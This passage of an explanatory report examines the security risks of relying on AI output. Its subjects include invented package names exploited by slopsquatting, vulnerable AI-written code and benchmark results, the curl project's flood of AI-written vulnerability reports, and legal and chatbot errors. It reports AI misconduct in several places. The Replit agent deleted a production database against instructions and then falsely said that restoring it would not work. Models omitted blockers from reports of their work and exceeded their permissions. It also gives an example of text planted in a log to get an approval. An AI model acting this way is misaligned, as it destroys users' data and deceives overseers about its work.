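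This is weak evidence that publishing such lists is safe. Churilov calculates that the study could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10.5%. Even if the true rate were 2%, nearly twice the overall rate, there would be a 17% chance of no registrations among 87 names. Few people may have noticed the list, as Churilov knows of 20 downloads of the archive and one public copy of the online folder. A list that made the news might attract far more attention.

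Researchers and defenders also register names to keep attackers out, so registering one is not necessarily an attack. Of the 25 packages, one contained malware, which npm removed. Two were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the other 22. The paper also does not establish whether whoever uploaded the malware chose the name because models invent it.

The models also suggested at least 23 names that had once belonged to malicious packages, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI. Churilov does not count these as invented, because the packages had existed before the models answered. He calls such names natural targets for slopsquatting, since models keep suggesting them after the registries have removed the malware. The risk is lower on npm, which has put its own harmless placeholders under the 13 names. No one else can claim those names while the placeholders remain.

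### What has happened outside the laboratory

The best-known test came from Bar Lanyado of the AI security company Lasso Security in 2024. Several models kept recommending a wrong name for a command-line tool from the AI company Hugging Face. *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes how Lanyado uploaded an empty package to PyPI under that name. Because automated scanners also download new packages, Lanyado uploaded a second one with a nonsense name to estimate how many downloads came from scanners. In three months, the first package had more than 30,000 downloads that Lanyado considered authentic.

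*Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives a lower count of more than 15,000 downloads between December 2023 and March 2024, and notes that it isn't clear whether AI-generated code led to them. Another known source is the installation instructions for an Alibaba research project, which were recommending the fake package by February 2024, according to a report from The Register in the AI Incident Database. Anyone who followed those instructions would have installed the package without consulting a model.

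Another invented name spread through instruction files for AI agents. According to Mynavi News' *AIが「存在しないパッケージ」を推薦、20万種類超を確認 新たな攻撃の入口に* (2026), a model had apparently blended the names of two real npm packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. The name reached 237 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, partly because people copied projects that already contained it. A researcher at Aikido Security registered the name to keep attackers from using it, and downloads followed.

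Attackers have also used invented package names. Between August and October 2025, the PhantomRaven campaign placed malicious packages on npm that stole developers' passwords and access keys. Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Malware Uses Invisible Dependencies to Infect Dozens of Packages* reports 126 packages with a total of 86,434 downloads. The malware started from a script that ran before installation, according to The Hacker News (2025). Koi Security, which uncovered the campaign, found that npm had removed the first 21 packages in August but that the attacker then uploaded 80 more, which went undetected until October.

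Koi Security judged that the attacker had deliberately chosen names that models invent. The download figures don't show how many victims found the packages through a model, and some downloads may have come from scanners.

In 2026, researchers at an Israeli start-up showed that AI agents will install strangers' packages on company networks. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) describes how they examined 8,265 files that companies publish on their websites to help AI systems find documentation, and found that 120 of them referred to packages or web domains that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful of these names and uploaded harmless packages that contacted their server when run.

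Within an hour, they had a response from a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen more followed from other companies. Records of which program had started each installation showed that agents including Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes were involved. The agents had taken the names from the companies' own documentation rather than inventing them. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* describes the documentation as outdated or itself hallucinated, so a model may have invented some of the names earlier.

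The same attack works with other names that a stranger can register. Li and Gao found that models also invent web domains, GitHub accounts and plug-ins for the systems that automatically build and test software. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls the version that uses invented domains "phantom squatting".

None of these cases documents a complete attack, in which a model invents a name, an attacker uploads malware under it, and a victim installs the malware on a model's advice. Each step has happened separately. Complete attacks may have happened without anyone noticing the model's part, since a victim who finds a malicious package may not know where the name came from.

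### How likely is a malicious installation?

An attack succeeds only if a model invents a package name, someone registers it, the package is malicious, and a developer or agent installs it. Multiplying the probabilities of these steps gives a rough estimate of how likely an attack is to succeed. The example below starts with one million responses to programming questions.

| Step | Rate | Number left | Basis for the rate |
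|---|---|---|---|
| The response contains an invented name | 3% | 30,000 | Churilov's tests, 2.2–3.4% |
| Someone has registered the name | 1% | 300 | Churilov's six-month follow-up |
| The package is malicious | 4% | 12 | At least 1 of 25 registered packages |
| The developer or agent installs it | 10% | about 1 | Unknown, so the figure is a guess |

The first rate is the best supported, but it comes from test questions, and real questions may differ. The second comes from a single study and is applied to all names alike. The third is a minimum, because Churilov did not inspect 22 of the 25 packages. If all 22 were malicious, the rate would be 92% and the estimate would rise from about 1 installation to about 28.

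The last rate depends on overreliance, and none of these studies measured it. Acceptance rates from experiments with puzzles or trivia are a poor substitute, because a developer who installs the wrong package may notice at once that the code doesn't work. An attacker could prevent that by making the package do what its name suggests. Only about 7% of the output that Spracklen and colleagues collected contained explicit install commands, so in most cases the developer or agent would have to install the package as an extra step.

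The calculation also leaves out how long a malicious package stays available. A package that npm removes within an hour can do much less damage than one that stays up for two months, as some of the PhantomRaven packages apparently did.

Multiplying averages understates the danger from a deliberate attack, because an attacker would pick the names that come up most often. The 104 shared names each appear about 130 times per million responses on average. If an attacker uploaded malware under one of them and people installed it 10% of the times it appeared, that would mean 13 installations per million responses, compared with the table's figure of about one. This assumes that the registry allows the name and doesn't remove the package.

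A simple defence is to check that a package exists before installing it, but this works only until an attacker registers the invented name. Systems that restrict a model to a list of real package names, such as the one in *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), have the same weakness if the list includes the attacker's package. Even a name that has existed for years can be the wrong one. *Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) gives the example of a model that recommends the package tabula for extracting tables from PDF files. That package formats plain-text tables and was last released in 2012, and the right choice is tabula-py.

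Registries may hold the best evidence on how often people try to install invented names, because they can log failed requests for packages that don't exist. Nesbitt and Larson coined the word "slopsquatting" while discussing these logs. They saw that the logs could show which invented names developers were trying to install, and therefore which would be most valuable to an attacker. Ordinary typing errors would appear in the same logs, so researchers would have to compare the logged names with lists of names that models invent.

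## How does insecure AI-written code get past the people who use it?

An invented package name at least causes an error until somebody registers it. Insecure code often gives no warning at all, because it does what the user asked for. Suppose a developer asks for code that looks up a student by name. An assistant might write either of these lines:

```javascript
db.all("SELECT * FROM students WHERE name = '" + name + "'");
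db.all("SELECT * FROM students WHERE name = ?", [name]);
```

Both lines return Ann's record for the name Ann, so both pass a functional test, which checks that software does what it should. But the first line joins the visitor's text to the command, so the database can treat that text as part of the command. A visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` turns the condition into "the name is blank or 1 equals 1". That is true of every row, so the database returns every student's record. Security engineers call this SQL injection, after the language programs use to query databases. The second line, a parameterised query, sends the name separately from the command, so the database searches for a student with that exact text as a name and finds none.

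Testing the name O'Brien would also reveal the flaw in the first line, because the apostrophe breaks the command. A developer who tests only names without apostrophes will see both lines work.

### Vulnerable suggestions from early assistants

*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) was the first systematic study of how often an AI assistant writes vulnerable code. The researchers prepared 89 unfinished programs, based mainly on a public list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses, and had GitHub Copilot suggest up to 25 ways to complete each one. Copilot then ran on OpenAI's Codex model. About 40% of the 1,689 completed programs were vulnerable. The researchers note that Copilot learned from public code containing many flaws, and that it produces the most likely continuation of the existing code, which need not be the best one.

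The researchers behind the 40% figure designed each program so that a naive completion could contain a particular weakness, so the figure doesn't measure how often everyday code is insecure. They checked only for that weakness and didn't test whether the programs worked. *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) reports that Siddiq and colleagues found certain weaknesses in only about 2% of Copilot's answers to a set of general programming exercises. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites a 2023 replication in which the share of Copilot's suggestions that were insecure fell from 36.54% to 27.25%.

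None of these experiments had users, so they show what the model wrote but not what a programmer would have kept.

### What programmers did with the suggestions

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people up to two hours for short programming tasks. Most participants were students, and 15% were professionals. The researchers randomly assigned 33 participants to use a Codex-based assistant and 14 to work without one. Everyone could search the internet. The researchers graded five tasks. The table shows the share of participants who wrote a secure answer.

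| Task | With assistant | Without assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number in C | 21% | 14% |

People who used the assistant did worse than those who didn't on the first four tasks. Neither group clearly did better on the C task, where many of the answers rated secure did not work or solved an easier problem.

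The best-known result comes from the database task, where the assistant often joined strings instead of using a parameterised query. The paper's text reports that 36% of assisted participants wrote code open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of unassisted participants (p = 0.041). But the results table gives 21% for the unassisted group, and only that figure makes the group's results add up to 14 people. With three vulnerable answers in that group instead of one, the difference would no longer be statistically significant. When the researchers pooled all five tasks and adjusted for experience and security training, the assistant's effect also fell just short of significance (p = 0.056), so the study is suggestive but weaker than its reputation.

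The study's results on confidence help explain how flaws get through. On every task, participants with the assistant were more confident, on average, that their answers were secure than participants without it. Those who trusted the assistant most tended to do worst. On the file task, average trust in the assistant's ability to write secure code was 4.0 among assisted participants with insecure answers and 1.5 among those with secure ones. One participant received signing code that was insecure and also lacked a line to load a library. The missing line caused an error, so the participant added it, wrote tests to check that the code worked, and submitted it without fixing the security flaw.

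Participants with security experience were more selective about using the assistant's outputs. On the database task, they copied about 7% of the outputs into their answers, compared with about 25% for participants without that experience.

Sandoval and colleagues found a much smaller effect. They gave 58 students two weeks to write a shopping-list program in C, and half of them received suggestions from a smaller Codex model as they typed. The researchers read all the code and counted the flaws. They then used a non-inferiority test to check whether the assisted students' rate of severe flaws per line was no more than 10% above the rate without the assistant. The result was significant for functions that compiled (p = 0.04) but just missed significance for functions that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06).

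In the assisted group, students typed 60% of the code and introduced 63% of the flaws, so the model's code was about as flawed as theirs. Students still accepted the model's mistakes. One memory error remained in the finished code of 24 assisted students, and in 17 of those cases it had first appeared in a suggestion.

The two experiments differ in ways that could explain why their results differ. Most of Perry and colleagues' tasks depended on knowing a safe method, such as which encryption library to use, and an assistant that suggests the wrong one can mislead somebody who would otherwise have looked it up. Sandoval and colleagues' task was difficult because it involved handling memory, where students made many mistakes even without an assistant. Perry and colleagues found no clear harm in their C task either.

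The two studies also measured different things. Perry and colleagues counted people whose answer was insecure, while Sandoval and colleagues mainly measured flaws per line, which stays the same if an assistant helps people write more code of the same quality. In Sandoval's study, students with an assistant completed 204 functions that compiled, compared with 139 in the other group. These functions averaged 2.2 severe flaws with an assistant and 2.1 without, so the assisted group's code had 451 severe flaws in total and the other group's had 290.

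### Code that works and code that is also secure

Both experiments used tools from 2022 that wrote a few lines or a single function. In early 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined "vibe coding" for describing a program in ordinary language and letting an assistant write it, with little line-by-line review. People who code this way judge the result mainly by whether it works, so researchers now often score whether code works separately from whether it is secure.

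*BAXBENCH* (2025) has 392 tasks in which a model writes the server side of a web application. For an online calculator, a functional test sends "3 + 4 - 2" and expects 5. Security tests then attack the same program, for example by sending a command in place of a sum, or a calculation so large that it ties up the server. Roughly half of the working programs were open to attack, according to *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026).

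Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, tested AI agents on large existing projects. They found 186 features that a human programmer had written insecurely and somebody had later fixed. They removed the code for each feature and asked an agent to write it again. The request described what the feature should do and didn't mention the flaw, although the agents did get a general reminder about security. The researchers then ran the project's functional tests, along with security tests based on the later fix.

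The best combination of agent and model, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote working code for 57.0% of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8%. About four in five of its working solutions were therefore insecure. In one of them, the agent rewrote a password check for Django, a popular framework for building websites. The new check refused logins correctly, but its response time depended on whether the username existed. An attacker could measure that difference to find out which accounts exist. Few people would notice the problem by trying to log in.

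Endor Labs, which sells tools for securing AI-written code, runs an extended version of this test. Compagna (2026), in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, explains that this version leaves out tasks whose security tests require details nobody could be expected to guess. It also gives no credit to an agent that looks up the original fix or recalls it from training. The table combines results from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* with the September 2026 figures in Haynes (2026), *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*. The last column is the difference between the previous two.

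| Agent and model | Results from | Works | Works and is secure | Works but is vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 | February 2026 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 39.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 67.6% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 60.9% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 82.1% | 34.1% | 48.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 49.8% |

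The security of AI-written code has improved quickly. About 43% of Fable 5.1's working solutions were secure, compared with about 14% of Sonnet 4's. These results supersede an earlier finding by Wessling, cited in *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), that newer and larger models were no more secure than older ones.

The last column matters most to someone who relies on functional tests, because it counts the flaws those tests miss. When Sonnet 4 failed, it often wrote code that didn't work, which a user would notice. Opus 4.6 wrote far more working code, but only about 14% of it was secure, roughly the same share as for Sonnet 4. As a result, the share of tasks that ended in a hidden flaw rose from 39% to 68%. That share has fallen since, but for the best model in September it was still higher than for Sonnet 4.

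Every task comes from a place where a human programmer once made a security mistake, so the test concentrates on difficult spots and its percentages don't measure how much of all AI-written code is vulnerable. Code that scores as secure has only passed the tests for one known flaw, and it could have others. The scoring also depends partly on judgement. If Endor Labs had counted fixes that it believes the models had memorised, Claude Opus 5 would have scored 46.4% for security instead of 32.4%, and would have beaten Fable 5.1. Endor Labs also revised some earlier scores after finding errors in its security scoring and kinds of cheating it had missed.

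Agents do much better on routine precautions in new applications. Amplifying, which studies the choices that coding agents make, had two agents build web applications and checked, for example, how the applications stored passwords and whether they slowed repeated login attempts. Across six applications each, Claude Opus 4.6 met 84.7% of the basic requirements and GPT-5.4 met 83.3%. The same Opus model scored 10.6% in Endor Labs' test with Claude Code, which shows how much the task matters. Amplifying's scoring method also produces higher scores, because it counts individual requirements rather than whole applications. With 25 basic tests per application, a score of about 84% means an average of four failures in each.

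The framework made more difference than the model. Applications built with FastAPI met 92% to 96% of the requirements, and those built with Next.js met 73% to 75%. A developer who gets good results with one framework could easily expect too much of the same agent with another.

Small scripts for office tasks can have similar problems, and their users may have no security training. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, gave ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini the same requests for automation scripts. They report exploitable vulnerabilities in every script. Of the 17 types of vulnerability they identified, 14 appeared in code from at least two of the models, so asking a second model would often have reproduced the problem. They used an AI tool, Claude Code, for the security review, so the results depend on how well it can tell a real weakness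 from a theoretical one.

### Vulnerable code that people kept

Code in a public project is better evidence of acceptance than a benchmark, because somebody chose to put it there. *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2023) examined snippets developers had used in their own projects. It found weaknesses in 29.5% of the Python snippets and 24.2% of the JavaScript ones, according to *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*. *Securing AI-Generated Code* reports that in a later study of 7,703 files attributed to AI tools, Schreiber and Tippe found at least one detectable weakness in 12.1%, and that Python did worst.

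The lower figure doesn't prove progress, because the two studies used different samples and methods. Both include only code that someone has attributed to an AI tool, which may not be typical of AI-written code. Public projects also include coursework and abandoned experiments, where a weakness may never put anyone at risk.

Most evidence from software in real use comes from individual cases. Zhao and colleagues cite reports of access keys left in plain text and of faulty login systems, some of which attackers had already exploited. *VibeGuard* (2026) describes a leak from Anthropic's Claude Code, a product reportedly built almost entirely by vibe coding. One release included a file containing the product's full source code, about 512,000 lines. The mistake was in how the release was packaged, so testing the program itself would not have revealed it. The leak is weak evidence about AI-written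 code in particular, because people make packaging mistakes too.

These cases can't be used to estimate how often AI-written code leads to break-ins. An investigator can't trace a break-in to a model without knowing which lines the model wrote, and finished software usually doesn't record this.

### Is human-written code any safer?

People also write plenty of vulnerable code. In Perry and colleagues' experiment, on each task, at most half of the participants without an assistant wrote a secure answer. Copying code without checking it is also an old habit. Perry and colleagues cite a study of Android apps in which 15.4% contained code copied from Stack Overflow, and 97.9% of those apps had vulnerabilities.

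A fair security comparison of AI-written and human-written code would give models and people the same work and check it the same way. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) describes the existing comparisons as small and narrow. In December 2025, CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, found about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written code as in human-written code, according to *VibeGuard*. That count includes issues of every kind, and developers may give AI different work from what they do themselves. The finding is reasonable evidence that AI-written code needs at least as much review as a colleague's, but it doesn't establish how much more dangerous the code is.

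### How much of the code does anyone review?

Surveys show that unreviewed code has become common, but they don't measure how much of it there is. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of subscribers to The Information, a technology news site, in which about 75% of respondents said they used vibe coding. These subscribers are not typical, and people who vibe code personal projects may still read every line at work. *Securing AI-Generated Code* cites research by Ji and colleagues in which developers skipped critical review and rated AI-written code as more secure than human-written code despite evidence to the contrary.

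Reviewing all AI-written code is expensive compared with generating it. In Endor Labs' test, Fable 5.1 produced 156 working solutions, 89 of them insecure. Haynes points out that a reviewer can't tell which are insecure without reading all of them. At $100 an hour and an assumed half-hour per solution, that would cost $7,800, while running the model for the whole test cost $672. Haynes's employer sells an alternative to manual review. Even at $7,800, the review would cost about $88 for each insecure solution if the reviewer caught them all, which is cheap compared with a serious break-in.

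A reviewer probably wouldn't catch all 89 vulnerable solutions. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers caught only 28 of 71 silent errors. At that rate, a reviewer would find about 35 of the vulnerable solutions and approve the other 54. This is only a rough estimate, because the experiment tested ordinary programming errors, not security flaws.

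## What happens when a wrong answer triggers an action?

Flawed code usually sits in a project for a while before anyone runs it, which gives a reviewer time to find the flaw. Other wrong answers lead to action within minutes or seconds. The harm they do depends largely on who or what checks the answer before the action happens.

### One error, three arrangements

Suppose a company's security assistant examines an alert about a machine that sends large amounts of data out of the network every night. The assistant concludes that an intruder is stealing files and recommends disconnecting the machine. The machine is actually a backup server sending the nightly backup.

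If the assistant can only give advice, an analyst has to carry it out by looking up the machine, finding out who runs it and changing the network settings. The analyst might doubt the advice on reading it, or might notice during these steps that the machine is named "backup-02", which suggests it is a backup server.

If the assistant prepares the command and asks for approval, the analyst can still refuse. But the analyst no longer has to look up the machine, so they judge the action mainly from the assistant's summary, which contains the error. If software disconnects the machine without asking, people can only correct the mistake afterwards, perhaps when somebody needs a backup and finds there isn't one.

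The table uses invented numbers for this example, except in the last column. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 20 are wrong. An analyst rejects 8 of the 20 on reading them and notices 6 of the other 12 when doing the work by hand. The last column has real data from a survey of security professionals by Darktrace, a company that sells AI security tools.

| Arrangement | Chances to catch the error before the action | Wrong actions | Security teams using it |
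|---|---|---|---|
| A person reads the advice and acts | On reading it and while carrying it out | 6 | 13% |
| A person approves the action | On reading the request | 12 | 70% |
| Software acts directly | None | 20 | 14% |

Most of these teams therefore depend on somebody reading requests carefully. If people approve requests out of habit, the figure of 12 is too low. Managers may not know which arrangement they have. Among executives, 18% thought their organisation let AI act independently, compared with 14% of all respondents.

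Human approval also has drawbacks. If the analyst wrongly rejects 5% of the 980 correct recommendations, 49 machines that need disconnecting stay on the network. Approval also takes time, and an intruder can do a lot of damage while a request waits. Letting software act alone is easiest to justify when the action is quick to undo, such as disconnecting a server, which can be reconnected in minutes. It is harder to justify for deleting a database, which may be impossible to recover.

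### A survey about risky AI advice

*Report claims AI is recommending risky security moves* (Cawley, October 2026) covered a survey by Illumio, a company that sells software for limiting which systems can connect to each other. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026), Illumio surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Their answers reflect what they believe and remember. Nobody compared the AI's recommendations with correct answers, so the results can't show how often AI gives risky advice.

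Three in four organisations reported an AI-related "security issue or warning sign" in the past year, but this figure should also be read with care because the phrase could cover anything from a break-in to a false alarm. Illumio also benefits if companies worry about what their agents can reach.

Managers are a better source on their own policies. Seventy per cent said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. About three in ten would let an agent run a security investigation or change a live system unchecked. This suggests that companies are moving towards the third arrangement, regardless of how good the AI's advice is.

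### False vulnerability reports at curl

The curl project has better evidence on the advice itself, because its maintainers check each report they receive. Curl is a free tool for transferring data, with billions of installations. For years the project ran a bug bounty, paying people who found security flaws in curl. Language models made it easy to write a convincing report without finding a flaw.

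*High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) examines one such report. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, found that the function named as the cause did not exist and the crash described in the report did not happen. The report also included a made-up session from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program. The submitter could have discovered this by trying to reproduce the crash.

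Because the submitter skipped that check, the maintainers had to assess the report themselves, which takes hours to days. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* (2026) describes seven reports that arrived within sixteen hours in January 2026. Some identified ordinary bugs, but none identified a vulnerability. Stenberg had already tried requiring reporters to declare their use of AI, but people soon stopped admitting to it. The project ended the bounty on 1 February, mainly to remove the reward for careless reports.

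The problem then changed unexpectedly fast. When curl returned in March to HackerOne, a platform for receiving vulnerability reports, false reports were no longer a problem. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, put the share of reports that identified a real vulnerability at about 15% to 16%, at least as high as in 2024, but reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Stenberg (2026) explains in *ignore the slop* that by October the project had received hundreds of reports within a few months, all written with some help from AI. They were usually accurate, though far too long.

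What AI tools still do badly is judge whether a bug is a security problem. In November, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that searches open-source software for vulnerabilities, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| No bug | 3 |
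| The exact opposite of the truth | 1 |

The last report recommended replacing curl's correct method with an inferior one, which would have introduced the vulnerability the report warned about. Maintainers read the report and rejected it. If an agent had applied the scanner's recommendations automatically, the flaw could have reached many machines.

The curl project confirmed 11% of the reports as vulnerabilities, below its average for the year, partly because it had raised its threshold for what counts as one. The 36 ordinary bugs were also worth knowing about. Still, if each report took four hours to assess (a guess at the low end of Stenberg's range), the batch took 180 hours, or 36 hours per confirmed vulnerability.

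Ignoring AI-written reports would save that time, but it would be underreliance. Stenberg argues that a project can't leave its users exposed to real flaws just because an AI found them. Since 26 October, curl has instead asked people to report low- and medium-severity problems in public, so that outsiders can help assess them. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) attributes this change entirely to the volume of reports and describes the main maintainers as overloaded.

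### An agent deletes a production database

Curl's maintainers could reject a bad recommendation before it had any effect, but Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, could not. In July 2025, he was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose service lets people create software by describing it. The agent deleted the application's production database, which held its live data, including records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

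Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes without permission. But this was only an instruction in the conversation, and the agent still had the access to delete the data. Help Net Security distinguishes instructions, which work only when the AI follows them, from a list of permitted actions that other software enforces. There was no barrier between the agent and the live data. After the incident, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones.

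The agent also told Lemkin, incorrectly, that restoring the earlier version of the database would not work. Lemkin tried anyway and recovered the data. If he had believed the agent, the loss could have become permanent. Most public information about the incident comes from Lemkin's own posts, which include the agent's explanation that it had "panicked" when a query returned nothing. That explanation is poor evidence of the cause because a model can produce a plausible but false reason for an action.

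TechTarget's *News brief* reports that the US agencies CISA and NSA, with partners in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, have since urged organisations not to give agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems.

### How one agent's error becomes another's input

Lemkin noticed the deletion because he was working with the agent. When agents work with one another, an error can spread further before a person notices it. In the backup example, the first agent might record the server as "compromised" in the company's list of machines. A second agent reads the list and cancels the server's passwords. A third deletes the stored backups because they came from a compromised machine.

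The second and third agents may respond correctly to the information they have. Neither has seen the network traffic that the first agent misread, and the one-word label doesn't indicate any uncertainty. Someone who asked all three whether the server was compromised would get three matching answers based on a single mistake.

Small error rates also add up along a chain of agents. If five agents each independently make a mistake in 1% of jobs, and none corrects another's work, about 4.9% of jobs contain a mistake (1 − 0.99^5). A later agent can lower this figure by checking the original evidence rather than merely trusting the previous agent's output.

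OWASP's list for agents calls this risk "Cascading Failures" (ASI08). TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises it as errors in one agent spreading through connected workflows. Aikido's *owasp top 10 agentic applications* gives the example of a planning agent that hallucinates and sends destructive tasks to several other agents.

The next entry, ASI09, is "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation". It covers cases where people approve harmful actions because an agent has explained them confidently and well. This is close to overreliance but narrower, because as Aikido describes it, an attacker or a misaligned agent (one that pursues aims its users did not intend) exploits the person's trust. For example, an attacker could plant text in a log file that leads a security assistant to request permission to switch off an alarm. The analyst would see a sensible-looking request from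 a familiar tool. The assistant could also make the same request by mistake, and the analyst would need the same check to stop it.

The evidence for cascading failures and trust exploitation is thinner than for some of the other entries. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, describe the listed risks as the experience of early users and name a real incident for six of the ten entries, but not for these two. They use the Replit case as their example of the tenth risk, "Rogue Agents", which covers concealment and self-directed action. That label emphasises the agent's behaviour, but it is equally useful to read the case as a mistake in delegation, because the agent had access it should never have had.

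### Relying on an agent's account of its own work

People who delegate a long task seldom watch every step. Suppose an administrator asks an agent to install a security update on 40 servers. The agent can't reach two of them, updates the other 38 and reports, "The update is installed and all checks passed." Every check the agent ran did pass. The administrator closes the task, and the two servers without the update stay open to attack.

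Nothing in the report looks wrong, just as nothing looks wrong in legal research that misses a precedent. To find the omission, the administrator would have to compare the report with the list of servers or ask each server which version it is running. Complete records of an agent's actions would help, but many organisations don't have them. In the Illumio survey, 84% of respondents said they could see how AI systems accessed their data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent took.

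Newer models don't necessarily give better accounts of their work. In two tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released in November 2026, failed more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the models, covers this behaviour under the heading "Blocker Deception". The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its summary that both models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

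The new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests, which look for behaviour that departs from what users and developers want. According to OpenAI's announcement, extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. Two tests can show that a more capable model is sometimes worse at describing its own work, but not how often users receive an incomplete report. A good record with an older model is therefore no reason to stop checking.

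OpenAI had already held back one model partly for this reason. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, did not accurately disclose its actions in some internal tests, and that it tended to exceed its permissions without checking back. These faults are worse together because a user who doesn't know that an agent has exceeded its task has no reason to undo its actions.

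### Invented cases in court

The brief with six made-up court decisions, mentioned earlier, came from *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal case in New York. Roberto Mata was suing the airline Avianca over an injury from a serving cart. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to look for precedents, and a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief without reading the decisions it cited.

Either lawyer could have looked for the decisions in a legal database. Schwartz instead asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it answered yes. This check was unreliable because it used the same source that had produced the error. Avianca's lawyers searched for the cases and couldn't find them. When the court asked for copies, Mata's lawyers filed texts that ChatGPT had also made up.

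In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to the judges whose names appeared on the false decisions. He saw nothing inherently improper in using AI for legal research, but he criticised the lawyers for failing to check the decisions and for standing by them after others questioned them.

The publicity didn't end the practice. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of rulings in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented AI material. It passed 500 cases in November 2025. The true number of such filings must be higher, since the database includes only those that somebody caught and a court addressed. In court, an opponent has a strong reason to check every citation, an advantage most workplaces lack.

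### A refund that did not exist

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a customer relied on a wrong answer from the airline's chatbot. Jake Moffatt needed to fly after a grandmother's death in November 2022 and asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that a customer could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused the refund.

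The chatbot's reply linked to a page with the correct policy, and Air Canada argued that Moffatt should have read it. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected that argument in February 2024, finding that a customer had no reason to expect one part of the airline's website to be less accurate than another. By that reasoning, Air Canada should have checked the chatbot's answers against its own rules. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

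The chatbot in this case may not have been a language model. The ruling does not explain how it worked, and Moffatt used it shortly before ChatGPT's release. People still often cite the case as an example of a language model's error, and OWASP includes it in its entry on misinformation. A company can be liable for what its chatbot tells customers, whether or not the chatbot uses a language model.

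### A poisoning after dietary advice

In a 2025 case report in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*, the physicians Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk described a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide bought online. He used it for three months, then came to a hospital convinced that a neighbour was poisoning him.

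The man had bromide poisoning, which can cause paranoia and hallucinations. He spent three weeks in hospital, part of that time under an involuntary psychiatric hold. He hadn't asked a doctor or pharmacist, who could have told him at the start that bromide was unsafe to eat.

The physicians never saw his conversation, so they couldn't confirm what answer ChatGPT had given him. When they asked an older version, GPT-3.5, what could replace chloride, the response included bromide. It also included a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so the answer he received may have been chemically correct but dangerous when applied to food.

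## What can technical checks catch, and what do they miss?

In most of the cases above, no software checked the answer before somebody acted on it. OWASP's 2025 entry recommends technical measures including retrieval, automatic validation of important outputs and secure coding practices. Some make wrong answers less common, while others catch them after the model has responded. Nearly all compare the answer with something, such as a document, a list of names or a set of tests, so they miss errors that the comparison doesn't cover.

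### Retrieval

In retrieval-augmented generation, the application searches for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. For a question about packages, these could be the registry's descriptions of a few that seem to fit.

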